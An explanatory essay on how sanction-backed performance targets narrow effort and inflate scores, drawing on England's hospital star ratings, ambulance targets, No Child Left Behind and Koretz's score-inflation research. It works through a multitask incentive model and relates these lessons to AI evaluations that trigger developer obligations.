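# How performance targets backed by sanctions narrow effort, and what this means for AI evaluations that trigger obligations

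## How a regime of targets, rankings and sanctions works

A performance target is a level that an organisation must reach on something an overseer can count, such as the share of emergency patients a hospital deals with within four hours. Governments use targets to steer bodies they cannot run directly. Soviet planners set production targets for state enterprises, New Zealand introduced targets across its whole government in the 1980s, and Britain began to publish league tables of school examination results in the 1990s. In a target regime, the overseer sets a level or rank, publishes the results and attaches consequences to them. Such regimes change what people do, though not always in the way the overseer hoped. The same difficulty may now arise for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because some of their duties depend on how their systems perform in tests.

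Every target regime serves a goal that nobody can measure in full, such as good hospital care. The overseer picks an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, and then sets a target level for it or ranks organisations by it. Once the results are published, bad ones lead to sanctions, meaning any unwelcome consequences, such as public naming, dismissal, lost money or lost freedom to act. Closer monitoring of those who fail is also a sanction, even where the overseer means it as help. A measure is high-stakes if it has consequences for the people measured and low-stakes if it is collected only for information.

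### England's star ratings

The star ratings that England gave its hospitals from 2001 to 2005 show all of these parts unusually clearly. The government began with trusts that ran acute hospitals (a trust is an organisation within the National Health Service, or NHS), added ambulance trusts in 2002 and covered every type of trust from 2003. By the middle of the decade, the system covered about 600 organisations, according to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). Each trust received a single rating, from zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. A few of these were "key targets", and the rest were part of a wider "balanced scorecard".

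The key targets largely determined a trust's star rating, and for hospitals these were targets for waiting times. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, set out the 2004–05 rules for ambulance trusts. A trust that fell far short on one key target got six penalty points, enough to leave it with no stars. Managers could easily follow that rule, but the method for separating two-star from three-star trusts was so complicated that a trust could struggle to work out why its rating had changed.

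Hospitals with three stars received public praise and "earned autonomy", a lighter regime of inspection and oversight, while those with zero stars were publicly shamed. In the first year, twelve hospitals received zero stars. The Secretary of State for Health called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs, according to Bevan and Hamblin. In October 2004 the *Sun*, which had a circulation of over three million, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of nine zero-rated hospitals. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital demanded changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms, and trusts with low ratings reported more difficulty recruiting.

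### Why publishing a result might change conduct

Hospital managers in England could lose their jobs, but many public rankings carry no formal penalty. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) gives three possible reasons why people might still respond to them. Staff who learn that their results are poor may improve them out of professional conscience, because the norms of their profession require it. Patients may act as customers and choose a better hospital. Or managers may want to protect the hospital's reputation, whether or not patients leave. These explanations lead to different predictions. If conscience is enough, a confidential report should work as well as a public one. If patients' choices drive improvement, hospitals with poor scores should lose patients.

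Hibbard's team checked both predictions in Wisconsin. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison buy health care, published a report that compared 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. The report listed the best performers at the top, and copies went out with the local newspaper and to employees' homes. The researchers then randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

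About nine months later the team asked hospitals what they were doing to improve (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003, *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*). In childbirth care, where scores had varied most, hospitals in the public report had on average 3.4 of seven possible improvement activities under way, against 2.5 for those with a private report and 2.0 for those with none. The gap was much wider among low scorers, where 88 per cent of hospitals in the public report were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery, against 27 per cent of those with a private report and 9 per cent of those with none, though this comparison covered only 34 hospitals.

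The two-year results showed the same pattern. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that had started with worse-than-expected childbirth scores, seven had left that category. About two thirds of the low scorers with a private report were still in it, as was a slightly smaller share of those with no report. Hibbard and colleagues found no shift in market share towards the better hospitals or away from the worse ones. Managers had expected a bad score to hurt their hospital's public image but not its business.

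This is decent evidence for reputation, but it doesn't come from a clean experiment. The 24 hospitals were in the public group because they were in the Alliance's area, and the Alliance's earlier work may have made them more willing to respond. When the team reanalysed the childbirth scores with controls for hospital size, the difference between public and private reports disappeared unless they left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen. In the same analysis, the privately informed hospitals improved more than the uninformed ones, so conscience seems to have some effect. The finding about customers may also be specific to that part of Wisconsin, where doctors mostly worked with a single hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors as well.

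From this work comes a list of conditions that a reporting system has to meet if it is to have an effect. As Bevan and Hamblin give it, there are four:

- the system ranks organisations;
- the overseer publishes the results and spreads them widely;
- the public can easily see who is doing well and who badly;
- later reports follow, which show whether performance has improved.

The star ratings met all four conditions (Hibbard's 2003 list has three, with ranking counted as part of ease of reading). Wales and Scotland also set waiting-time targets, but they published no ranking and relied on hospitals to act on what they knew. Reported waits fell sharply in England, while those in Wales and Scotland at first got worse. Bevan and Hamblin take this as a sign that reputation mattered, but they concede that separating the effect of shame from that of the threat to chief executives' jobs needs further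 research. They also infer that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known adages describe what pressure does to a measure. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, 2018). In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald T. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

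Under Goodhart's law, a figure that used to track something stops tracking it once people know that the figure will be held against them. The main difference is that Campbell's law also includes damage to the activity itself, which Goodhart's wording does not imply. Campbell's own example was the school achievement test. Under ordinary teaching, the test may be a good guide to what pupils know. Once scores become the aim of teaching, he argued, they lose their value as a guide, and the teaching suffers as well.

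Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart, and that people have since stretched Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, and it is much stronger than what Goodhart wrote. Campbell's and Goodhart's original laws describe tendencies without predicting how large the distortion will be in a particular case, and a measure that has lost some accuracy may still be useful.

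### What an overseer cannot tell from a good result

To show more exactly where the problem arises, Bevan and Hood divide everything a hospital does into four parts: priorities with good measures, priorities with only poor measures, priorities with no usable data, and everything the overseer has not made a priority. Good measures can be read like dials, and waiting times come closest to this. Poor measures are "tin openers", a phrase Bevan and Hood take from earlier writers, because they give a reason to investigate but do not settle what is wrong. A high crude death rate is one example. Much of the quality of treatment was a priority with no usable data.

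Rating a hospital on what the overseer can measure assumes that unmeasured performance matters little, or at least rises and falls with measured performance. This was a weak assumption under the star ratings. In the 1990s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates in children's heart surgery. This became a national scandal, but Bevan and Hood point out that it would not have damaged the hospital's star rating. They also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. Even the measurements were less reliable than they looked. In 2004–05, official figures put the share of emergency patients dealt with within four hours at 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported being dealt with in that time.

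The people whose work produces the figures respond to oversight in different ways. Some volunteer their own failures, as St George's Healthcare in London did in 2000 when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of poor results. Others try honestly, and neither advertise their failures nor hide them. Others share the overseer's broad aims but will game a target if they have reason and opportunity. A few reject the aims and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. An overseer seldom knows the mix, which can also change, since honest managers may start gaming when they see gamers get better ratings.

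For an overseer in this position, the news that a hospital has met its target is consistent with four quite different situations:

- All is well, in the measured parts of the work and everywhere else.
- The measured work is as good as it looks, but the staff achieved this at the expense of work that nobody measures. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.
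- The figures are good and the conduct behind them defeats the purpose. After the government asked family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many practices refused to book appointments any further ahead than that.
- The hospital missed the target, and someone arranged the data to hide it.

All four look the same in the published table. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside it, such as a patient survey, an inspection or an audit of the records.

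Gaming means improving the reported result in ways that work against the target's purpose, and it has four main forms. Narrowing of effort means shifting real work from the unmeasured parts of a job to the measured parts. The overseer wants some narrowing, since a target is meant to set priorities, but it becomes gaming when the neglected work matters to the goal. Teaching to the measure means working in ways that exploit what the indicator samples or how someone measures it, so that the indicator improves more than the thing it stands for. Displacement means moving hard cases or harm to people, places or times that the indicator does not cover. Misreporting means recording a result that differs from what happened.

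A case from English emergency departments shows why the labels matter. Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds. This is closest to teaching to the measure, because staff exploited the definition of a bed and patients were no better off. If a hospital had instead pulled nurses off other wards to open real beds, that would have been narrowing, and the emergency patients would have benefited. Keeping patients in ambulances outside the door, as some hospitals did under the four-hour target, is displacement. A clerk who recorded a thirteen-hour wait as eleven would have been misreporting, and an auditor who checked only the recorded times would have caught this but none of the other responses. The categories can overlap. Bevan and Hood class the exploitation of ambiguous definitions with outright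 fabrication, which would make counting a trolley as a bed a form of misreporting.

An evaluation-triggered obligation also combines an indicator, a cut-off and a cost. It is a duty on an AI developer that begins, ends or changes with the result of a test of its model. A developer might have to add safeguards or hold back a release once a test shows that the model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability.

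## Why effort moves towards what is measured

Narrowing effort is the only form of gaming that requires no dishonesty. A head teacher who gives reading an extra hour a week because the government tests it breaks no rule, and the children may well read better as a result. Any harm comes from taking that hour from other lessons. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much the two kinds of work compete and how valuable the unmeasured work is. Economists have a fairly simple model that combines these two factors.

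### The multitask model

In economic models of incentives, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. In most of the older models the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of a strong reward was risk. A salesman on commission loses income in a bad year through no fault of his own, so his employer has to pay him extra to accept that risk. Yet fixed wages are common even where employers can measure output well, and they should be rare there if risk were the only drawback. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained much of this puzzle with a model in which the agent has several tasks. A reward for one task then not only makes the agent work harder but also changes how the agent divides attention among the tasks.

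They began with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the standardised tests, and thought a fixed wage would be better. The same teacher could work harder and also narrow their teaching in this way. Piece rates cause a similar problem in factories, where they can raise the volume of output while workers let quality slip or neglect their machines. Soviet planners had the problem on a national scale, and Bevan and Hood list neglect of quality among the well-documented distortions that Soviet targets produced.

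Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their model that people will do some work without any reward, because they enjoy it up to a point. This assumption makes no difference to the best contract when there is only one task. It can matter a great deal when there are several, because people's willingness to work unrewarded may be the only reason the unmeasured work continues.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the model has two tasks. The agent chooses an amount x of measured effort and y of unmeasured effort. She values each unit of either at b, whether from conscience, pride or enjoyment. The overseer adds a reward r for each unit of x. A sanction for doing badly works the same way, because each unit of x reduces her penalty.

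The burden of her effort is ½(x² + y² + 2gxy). The squared terms mean that each further unit of work on a task is harder than the one before. The number g is how strongly the tasks affect each other. When g is positive, doing more of one task makes the other harder, for example because both have to be done in the same hours. When g is zero, the tasks are independent, and when g is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier.

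The agent does best by extending each task until the next unit costs her exactly what she gets from it:

x + gy = b + r

y + gx = b

Solving the two equations together gives:

x = b/(1 + g) + r/(1 − g²)

y = b/(1 + g) − gr/(1 − g²)

These hold for g between −1 and 1, as long as neither x nor y is negative. The reward r raises x and, if g is positive, lowers y, even though nobody told the agent to neglect anything.

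The public also has a view of what the work is worth. Let the public value be x + ky, where k is the worth of a unit of unmeasured work compared with a unit of measured work. With b = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward r | Measured effort x | Unmeasured effort y | Public value if k = 1 | Public value if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
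| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An overseer who watches only x sees performance triple. Total effort, x + y, rises from 1.33 to 2, so the agent is working harder. But only half of the 1.33 units that x gains is new effort. The other half comes from y, which falls to zero.

Whether the public is better off depends on k. Leaving effort costs aside, each unit of r changes the public value by (1 − kg)/(1 − g²), which is positive only if kg is below 1. With g at 0.5 the break-even point is k = 2. So the same sanction, applied to the same agent and producing the same response, helps when k is 1 and harms when k is 3, and no amount of data on x would reveal which of these is the case. (The rule stops applying once y reaches zero, because then there is nothing left to lose. At k = 3, though, r would have to rise to 1.67 just to bring the public value back to where it started.)

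If the tasks support each other, rewarding measured work also increases effort on unmeasured work. With g at −0.5, both kinds of effort start at 2, and a reward of 1 for measured work raises x to 3.33 and y to 2.67. For example, a hospital might buy a better booking system to meet a waiting-time target, and the system might also make other appointments easier to arrange. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the case for rewarding work on basic skills gets stronger if that work makes it easier for a teacher to teach higher-order thinking.

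So far the sums ignore what the effort costs the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom include that cost, along with the agent's own satisfaction in the work and the cost of exposing her to an unreliable measure. Applied to this example, their formula for the best reward becomes:

r = (1 − kg) / (1 + ρσ²(1 − g²))

Here ρ is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of random error in the measure. The dividing line is still at kg = 1. When k is 1, the best reward is 0.5 if the measure has no error. It drops to about 0.29 if ρσ² is 1, because the agent needs compensation for the risk.

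At k = 3 the formula gives a negative number, so the overseer would do best to penalise measured work. No government is likely to fine schools for good scores, and a school could avoid the fine by doing badly on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom recognise that where agents can freely lower their own results, the best reward may be zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

### Why an accurate measure may still be a poor one to reward

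Random error and the neglect of other work are separate problems, and the formula treats them separately. Better clocks, larger samples and stricter audits reduce σ² but don't change k or g. An overseer who cleans up the data and then raises the stakes because they now consider the figures reliable has dealt with the random error but not the neglect of other work.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied the more general case where the agent's reward depends on something other than the principal's actual objective. Such contracts usually don't produce the best possible effort, even from an agent who doesn't mind risk, and how well they do depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's analysis as showing that an imperfect proxy leads the agent to work hard in the wrong circumstances, and that the principal's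 best response is to weaken the incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, liken contracts that leave things out to the reward functions programmers write for AI systems.

Bevan and Hood conclude from the multitask model that adding more indicators is a limited remedy. In their reading, both a few good measures and a larger set of poor ones will involve serious distortion if important parts of the work are not covered.

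### The case for weak incentives

When g = 1 in the example, the two tasks compete completely, so an hour spent on one is an hour not spent on the other. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then leads the agent to put all its effort into that task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worth nothing to her if the contractor neglects those unmeasured things entirely. The best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. He does as much work as he is content to do without a bonus, and divides his time as the homeowner wishes because he has no preference of his own. If he were paid a bonus for speed, he would spend all of his time on speed.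 Clauses that reward timely completion are uncommon in home remodelling, though delays are frequent and disruptive. They are common in commercial building, where the work is standard enough for buyers to specify the quality and check it.

This argument for weak incentives holds only if the unmeasured work matters a good deal, if it competes with the measured work for the same attention, and if the agent would do a fair amount of it without a reward. Without that goodwill, weak incentives protect little. With b at zero and g at 0.5, the agent in the example does no unmeasured work whether or not there is a reward, so removing the reward only stops the measured work. Much of the disagreement about targets is about how much goodwill there was to lose. People who think that schools and hospitals were coasting before the targets came in tend to see much less to lose than people who think that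 professional conscience already motivated most of the effort.

Weak incentives may also fail to change anything. Weisbrod (2025), in *Incentives in K-12 Education*, argues for weaker financial rewards in American schools, but accepts that negligible rewards for higher test scores would probably have little or no effect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave as the model predicts. In the electronics industry, many firms used their own employees to sell in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using employees was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants, which are otherwise very similar, typically have no explicit incentive tied to sales or profits. A franchisee also owns the long-term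 value of the restaurant, and so has a reason not to sacrifice that value for this month's takings.

These patterns fit the theory, but they show how firms write contracts, not what workers do when a contract changes. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reports that empirical studies had also found workers moving effort towards the tasks their pay depended on. This leads to the prediction, also in the review, that people in complex jobs, who have many chances to shift effort between tasks, will mostly not have explicit performance contracts.

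Another remedy in the model, besides lower rewards, is to divide the work so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another has the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. The person on strong incentives then has no unmeasured work to neglect. This is feasible only where the tasks can be separated. A school might be able to separate drilling in arithmetic from teaching mathematical reasoning, but it is doubtful that pupils would benefit.

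A government that publishes ratings faces a further difficulty because it cannot simply choose r. Much of the sanction is the public's reaction, and the government controls only what the public sees. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models this kind of problem. A rating agency sees a noisy indicator and decides how much of it to reveal to a market, which then pays the agent what it believes the work is worth. The agent can do productive work or "window dressing", which improves the indicator but adds no value.

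If the agency only has to encourage productive work, and better results on the indicator are always stronger evidence of effort, it should publish every result exactly. But if effort can also go into window dressing, a coarser rating may be better. When results become steadily more informative about productive work relative to window dressing as they rise, or steadily less so, the best rating may merge all the results at one end of the scale into a single grade and report the rest exactly. Merging results can weaken the incentive where a strong one would do the most damage. To design such a rating, however, an overseer would have to know how each kind of effort affects the indicator, and overseers of hospitals and schools seldom know that.

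### What the model leaves out

In the worked example, every unit of x earns the same reward. Most target regimes instead attach the sanction to a cut-off, so one more success can matter a great deal to an organisation just below the line and not at all to one far above it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter, in work like piece-rate production or commission selling, and they acknowledge when they apply it more broadly. The agent also chooses her effort only once, so she has no reason to hold back to keep next year's target low. Finally, the example treats every unit of x as real work, whereas their full model allows for agents who manipulate the figures.

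The example also holds b fixed, but a sanction might change it. Bevan and Hood cite the argument that targets can turn public-spirited staff into self-interested ones by rewarding whoever produces the right numbers. If a reward of 0.5 also reduced b from 1 to 0.8, unmeasured effort would fall to 0.2 instead of 0.33, and measured effort would reach only 1.2 instead of 1.33. A target may also raise b by persuading staff that a neglected problem matters.

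Finally, within a hospital, the chief executive who will lose her job over a missed target may have a quite different value of b from the doctor who sees what happens to the patients. The chief executive may also control how appointments are scheduled.

### Ambulance calls with and without a target

English ambulance services offer something close to a test of the model, because the star ratings gave much more weight to some emergency calls than to others. The services sorted calls into category A (possibly immediately life-threatening), category B (serious but not immediately life-threatening) and category C (neither). The two key targets applied only to category A. Services had to reach 75 per cent of these calls within 8 minutes, and 95 per cent within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones.

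For category B and C calls together, the wider scorecard included a target of 95 per cent within 14 or 19 minutes. This carried much less weight, and until the final year a service could not tell in advance what a given result would do to its rating, because that depended on how other services performed. No target covered how many B and C calls a service reached within 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin give the number of services that met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 after that:

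| Standard | Place in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard target, dropped in April 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

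The largest improvement came where the sanction was strongest. Ambulance services were supposed to meet the 8-minute target for category A calls by March 2001, but only three did in the year to that month. Star ratings for these services began in 2002, and three years later 26 met the target. Over the same period, the number that reached the same standard for other calls did not change.

The scorecard target was a weak incentive and had little effect. The number of services that met it rose to 18 but fell to 11 before the target lapsed. The number fell again, to seven, in the first six months of 2004–05, when there was no target for these calls. In October 2004 the government introduced a key target for category B calls alone, and ten services met it over the following six months. The two figures are not comparable and so do not show a recovery, because the later one leaves out category C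 calls and covers the winter half of the year.

Some of the ambulance services' work was certainly new, rather than moved from elsewhere. London's service carried out an improvement plan and went from reaching 40 per cent of category A calls within 8 minutes to reaching 75.1 per cent. In Essex, new managers improved staffing and morale, developed out-of-hours care and bought vehicles and equipment. Some services also altered their recorded times, but inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic alterations added no more than 6 per cent to a service's result, far less than the improvement in many places.

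It is harder to tell what happened to the other calls, because their count in the table is one from the start and had almost no room to fall. The range of results gives slightly more information. The slowest service reached 40 per cent of its B and C calls within 8 minutes in 2001–02 and only 27 per cent in 2004–05, while the fastest went from 82 to 85 per cent. So some patients were waiting longer, at least in the slowest services. If services had more staff and vehicles, and had divided them as before, responses to other calls should also have become faster. They did not, which suggests that category A took most of the new capacity and some of the old. Inspectors also heard concerns that urgent requests from family doctors, which did not count as category A, could get lower priority as a result.

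This shift may still have been worthwhile. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of cardiac arrests in Scotland in the 1990s. Of the patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes, 6 per cent survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that this would have been 8 to 10 per cent if crews had arrived within 8 or 5 minutes. A fast response matters less to someone with a broken wrist. If category A does contain the patients for whom speed matters most, k should be well below 1 in the model, and the shift would be what the government wanted.

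We cannot be sure of this, because each service decided for itself what counted as category A, and the share of calls it put there ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Bevan and Hood report that patients in urgent need sometimes got a lower priority than less serious cases in category A. For those patients k was above 1, and the target made their position worse. The loose definition also weakens the comparison, because a service could improve its category A figures by moving slow calls into category B without sending any ambulance faster. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, though inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

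### The eye clinic

Ambulance services could buy more ambulances, but the hospital that delayed its eye patients' follow-up appointments, which no target covered, seems only to have moved effort from one group of patients to another.

When the number of appointments is fixed, each extra new patient displaces one existing patient. The sanction then does good only if an appointment is worth more for a new patient than for an existing one, that is, if k is below 1. Here k was probably above 1, because some new patients turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, whereas a patient who is due to return usually has a condition that a doctor thought worth watching.

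The count of 25 patients who lost their vision comes from the hospital's clinical incident forms. Bevan and Hood, who take the case from a parliamentary committee's 2003 report on targets, say the true number is probably higher.

A single case cannot show how often this happened. There was no systematic audit of gaming under the star ratings, and Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how far losses in unmeasured work offset the reported gains. But the eye clinic does show that the losses can be severe even when every reported figure is true and every new patient is seen on time.

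### Teaching time under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in the United States in 2002, required schools to test pupils in reading and mathematics, and later in science, and linked federal money to the scores. A school that failed to make "adequate yearly progress" could face sanctions. According to Weisbrod, teachers and principals responded by giving more classroom time to the tested subjects and less to social studies, philosophy, art and physical education. Science is the clearest example, because it gained time once it became a tested subject, although what children needed to know about it had presumably not changed.

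Unless a school lengthens its day, an extra hour of reading must replace an hour of something else, the same trade-off the eye clinic faced with its appointments. This swap benefits children only if the hour of reading is worth more to them than the hour it replaced. Total effort may still have risen, since test-based sanctions might have led teachers to prepare lessons more carefully or teach with more energy in the same hour.

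In some classrooms, moving time from history to reading was probably worthwhile. A child who can barely read gets little from a history textbook, and extra reading lessons may make the remaining history lessons easier to teach, which is the case where g is negative. But the law put the same pressure on classes that already read well, where the change could mean another round of practice in place of the week's only art lesson.

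Settling the matter would require evidence on how many hours moved, results from the subjects that lost time (preferably from tests with no consequences attached), and a judgement about how much art or history is worth compared with reading. Weisbrod thinks strong rewards for test scores do more harm than their supporters believe, but acknowledges that evidence comparing the dangers with the benefits is scarce and anecdotal.

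## Teaching to the measure

Teaching to the measure makes a score misleading because the score rises by more than pupils' learning does. Moving an hour from history to reading, by contrast, leaves the reading score accurate. Schools provide the best evidence of teaching to the measure because researchers can give pupils a second test and compare the results.

### How a test samples a subject

Jacob (2002) noted in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* that even the most comprehensive exam can cover only a fraction of the skills and topics in its field. Testing specialists call the whole field the "domain" and the part tested the "sample". A school test, like an AI benchmark, is useful because the sample is a guide to the domain, just as a poll of a thousand voters is a guide to an election. The poll stops being a guide if a candidate learns which voters will be polled and campaigns only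 to them.

Suppose a subject has 100 topics, but the test draws on the same 40 every year. At first, pupils know 20 of the tested topics and 30 of the other 60, so their score of 50 per cent matches their knowledge of the whole subject. Their teachers then notice which topics recur and concentrate on them. Pupils come to know 36 of the tested topics but only 10 of the others, so their score rises to 90 per cent while their knowledge of the whole subject falls from 50 per cent to 46.

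| | Tested topics known (of 40) | Other topics known (of 60) | Score | Topics known (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 30 | 50% | 50 |
| Tested topics gain, others lose | 36 | 10 | 90% | 46 |
| Tested topics gain, others hold steady | 36 | 30 | 90% | 66 |

The last row shows that scores can inflate even when pupils forget nothing. These pupils have learned 16 more topics, but their score has risen by 40 points, so 24 of those points are score inflation. Score inflation is the part of a rise that does not reflect a rise in what the score stands for. In the middle row, all 40 points are inflation.

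Nobody has cheated in either case, and pupils do know the topics they get right. The error is to treat 90 per cent as a measure of all 100 topics. Moving teaching time from geometry to arithmetic therefore inflates the mathematics score if the test has little geometry and people still read the score as a measure of mathematics. Moving time from history to mathematics does not inflate it, because nobody treats the mathematics score as evidence about history.

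### Which kinds of preparation inflate scores

Much of the work on score inflation comes from Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classified forms of test preparation by their likely effect on whether a gain can be trusted. Koretz's main distinctions are these:

- **Working harder.** Teachers and pupils put in more hours or more effort. Pupils learn more, and the gain is real.
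- **Teaching better.** Pupils learn more in the same time, and again the gain is real.
- **Reallocating time.** Teachers move time towards tested material. Scores inflate if the material that loses time is part of what the score is supposed to represent.
- **Aligning lessons with the test.** Teachers match the curriculum to the content of the test. This can produce real gains or inflated ones, for the same reason as reallocation.
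- **Coaching.** Teachers drill features that are peculiar to the test, such as the way it words a certain type of problem. A little of this can make a score more accurate, because a pupil who has never seen the format may do worse than she should. Beyond that it mostly produces inflation.
- **Cheating.** Someone gives pupils the answers or alters their answer sheets. The whole gain is inflation.

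The categories overlap in a classroom. A teacher who works longer hours but spends all the extra time on the 40 recurring topics is both working harder and shifting the balance of what pupils learn.

Aligning teaching with a test can inflate scores even when the test covers important material, though people often defend it as harmless. In Education Week (2008), Koretz described a speaker who insisted that teaching to the test was no problem in her school because the state's test measured important knowledge and skills. He called this nonsense, since "alignment is just reallocation by another name". Teaching something important is better than wasting time, but whether scores inflate also depends on how important the material is that the school now teaches less.

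### A second test without stakes

The standard check is to give pupils a second test of the same subject that has no consequences and that nobody has prepared them for. If pupils have learned the subject, they should do well on both. In the example, the pupils in the middle row would score about 46 per cent on a test drawn at random from all 100 topics. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that surveys of teachers are weaker evidence if policymakers suspect that teachers are simply resisting accountability.

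Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, ran this check in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. Scores were in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national midpoint for third-graders tested in spring and each tenth was one month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school's results were:

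| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.8 |

The published scores dipped in 1987 and then recovered, but scores on the old test did not recover, and pupils were about four months behind those of 1986. In 1990 the gap between the two tests was about six months, after the researchers put them on comparable national norms. Five of the 36 schools did at least a year worse on the old test, and one did more than three years worse. The share of minority pupils had hardly changed on average, so a different intake does not explain the decline.

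To check whether pupils had done worse on the different test because it didn't count, the researchers gave another sample of pupils a parallel version of the district's current test, with new questions of the same kind and no consequences. Scores came within one month of the official ones, so low effort was unlikely to be the main cause, though practice on the official test may have hidden a small effect. The result also suggests that teachers had not just drilled the exact questions on the official test. What pupils had learned carried over to similar new questions, but much less well to the different test.

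A third comparison used a test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content as the district's test in a different format, with some open-ended questions. They first tried it in two other districts so they could adjust for its greater difficulty. In mathematics, pupils scored seven months lower on it than on the district's own test.

The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. Reading scores on the new test had barely risen since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated.

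These findings were preliminary and covered one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that neither the district nor its tests were named. The researchers had promised confidentiality because the study was politically risky, and that risk led another district to withdraw weeks before testing. The objection is still fair, because nobody else could check the results against the district's records.

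The critics also doubt that stakes are the cause. In the 1980s a doctor, John Cannell, found that every state using nationally normed tests reported scores above the national average. Many researchers blamed high stakes, but Phelps objects that those tests had no stakes, and that Cannell blamed cheating by educators and lax security. Part of this dispute is about what counts as a stake. Koretz told Tes, an education magazine, that even without concrete rewards and penalties, it is enough for teachers to think the scores are what will matter for them. On this view, publishing results can create stakes. But that makes it harder to test whether stakes are the cause, because few published scores would count as low-stakes.

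### Texas and its two sets of scores

A gap similar to the district's appeared across Texas in the 1990s. Pupils there had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how schools judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these scores with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for pupils or schools.

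Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread) on the national test, much as they did elsewhere in the country. On the state test, they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the ethnic group. For comparison, being in a small class instead of a large one raised third-graders' reading scores by about 0.25 in a well-known Tennessee study. The gap between white and black pupils in Texas shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on the national one.

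Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on the national test, well ahead of the country as a whole, though the gains on the state test were much larger. Another team at RAND had praised Texas's national results a few months earlier. The two papers could both be right, because pupils in Texas may have been learning more than similar pupils elsewhere while state test scores overstated their progress. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* nevertheless treats the papers as directly conflicting.

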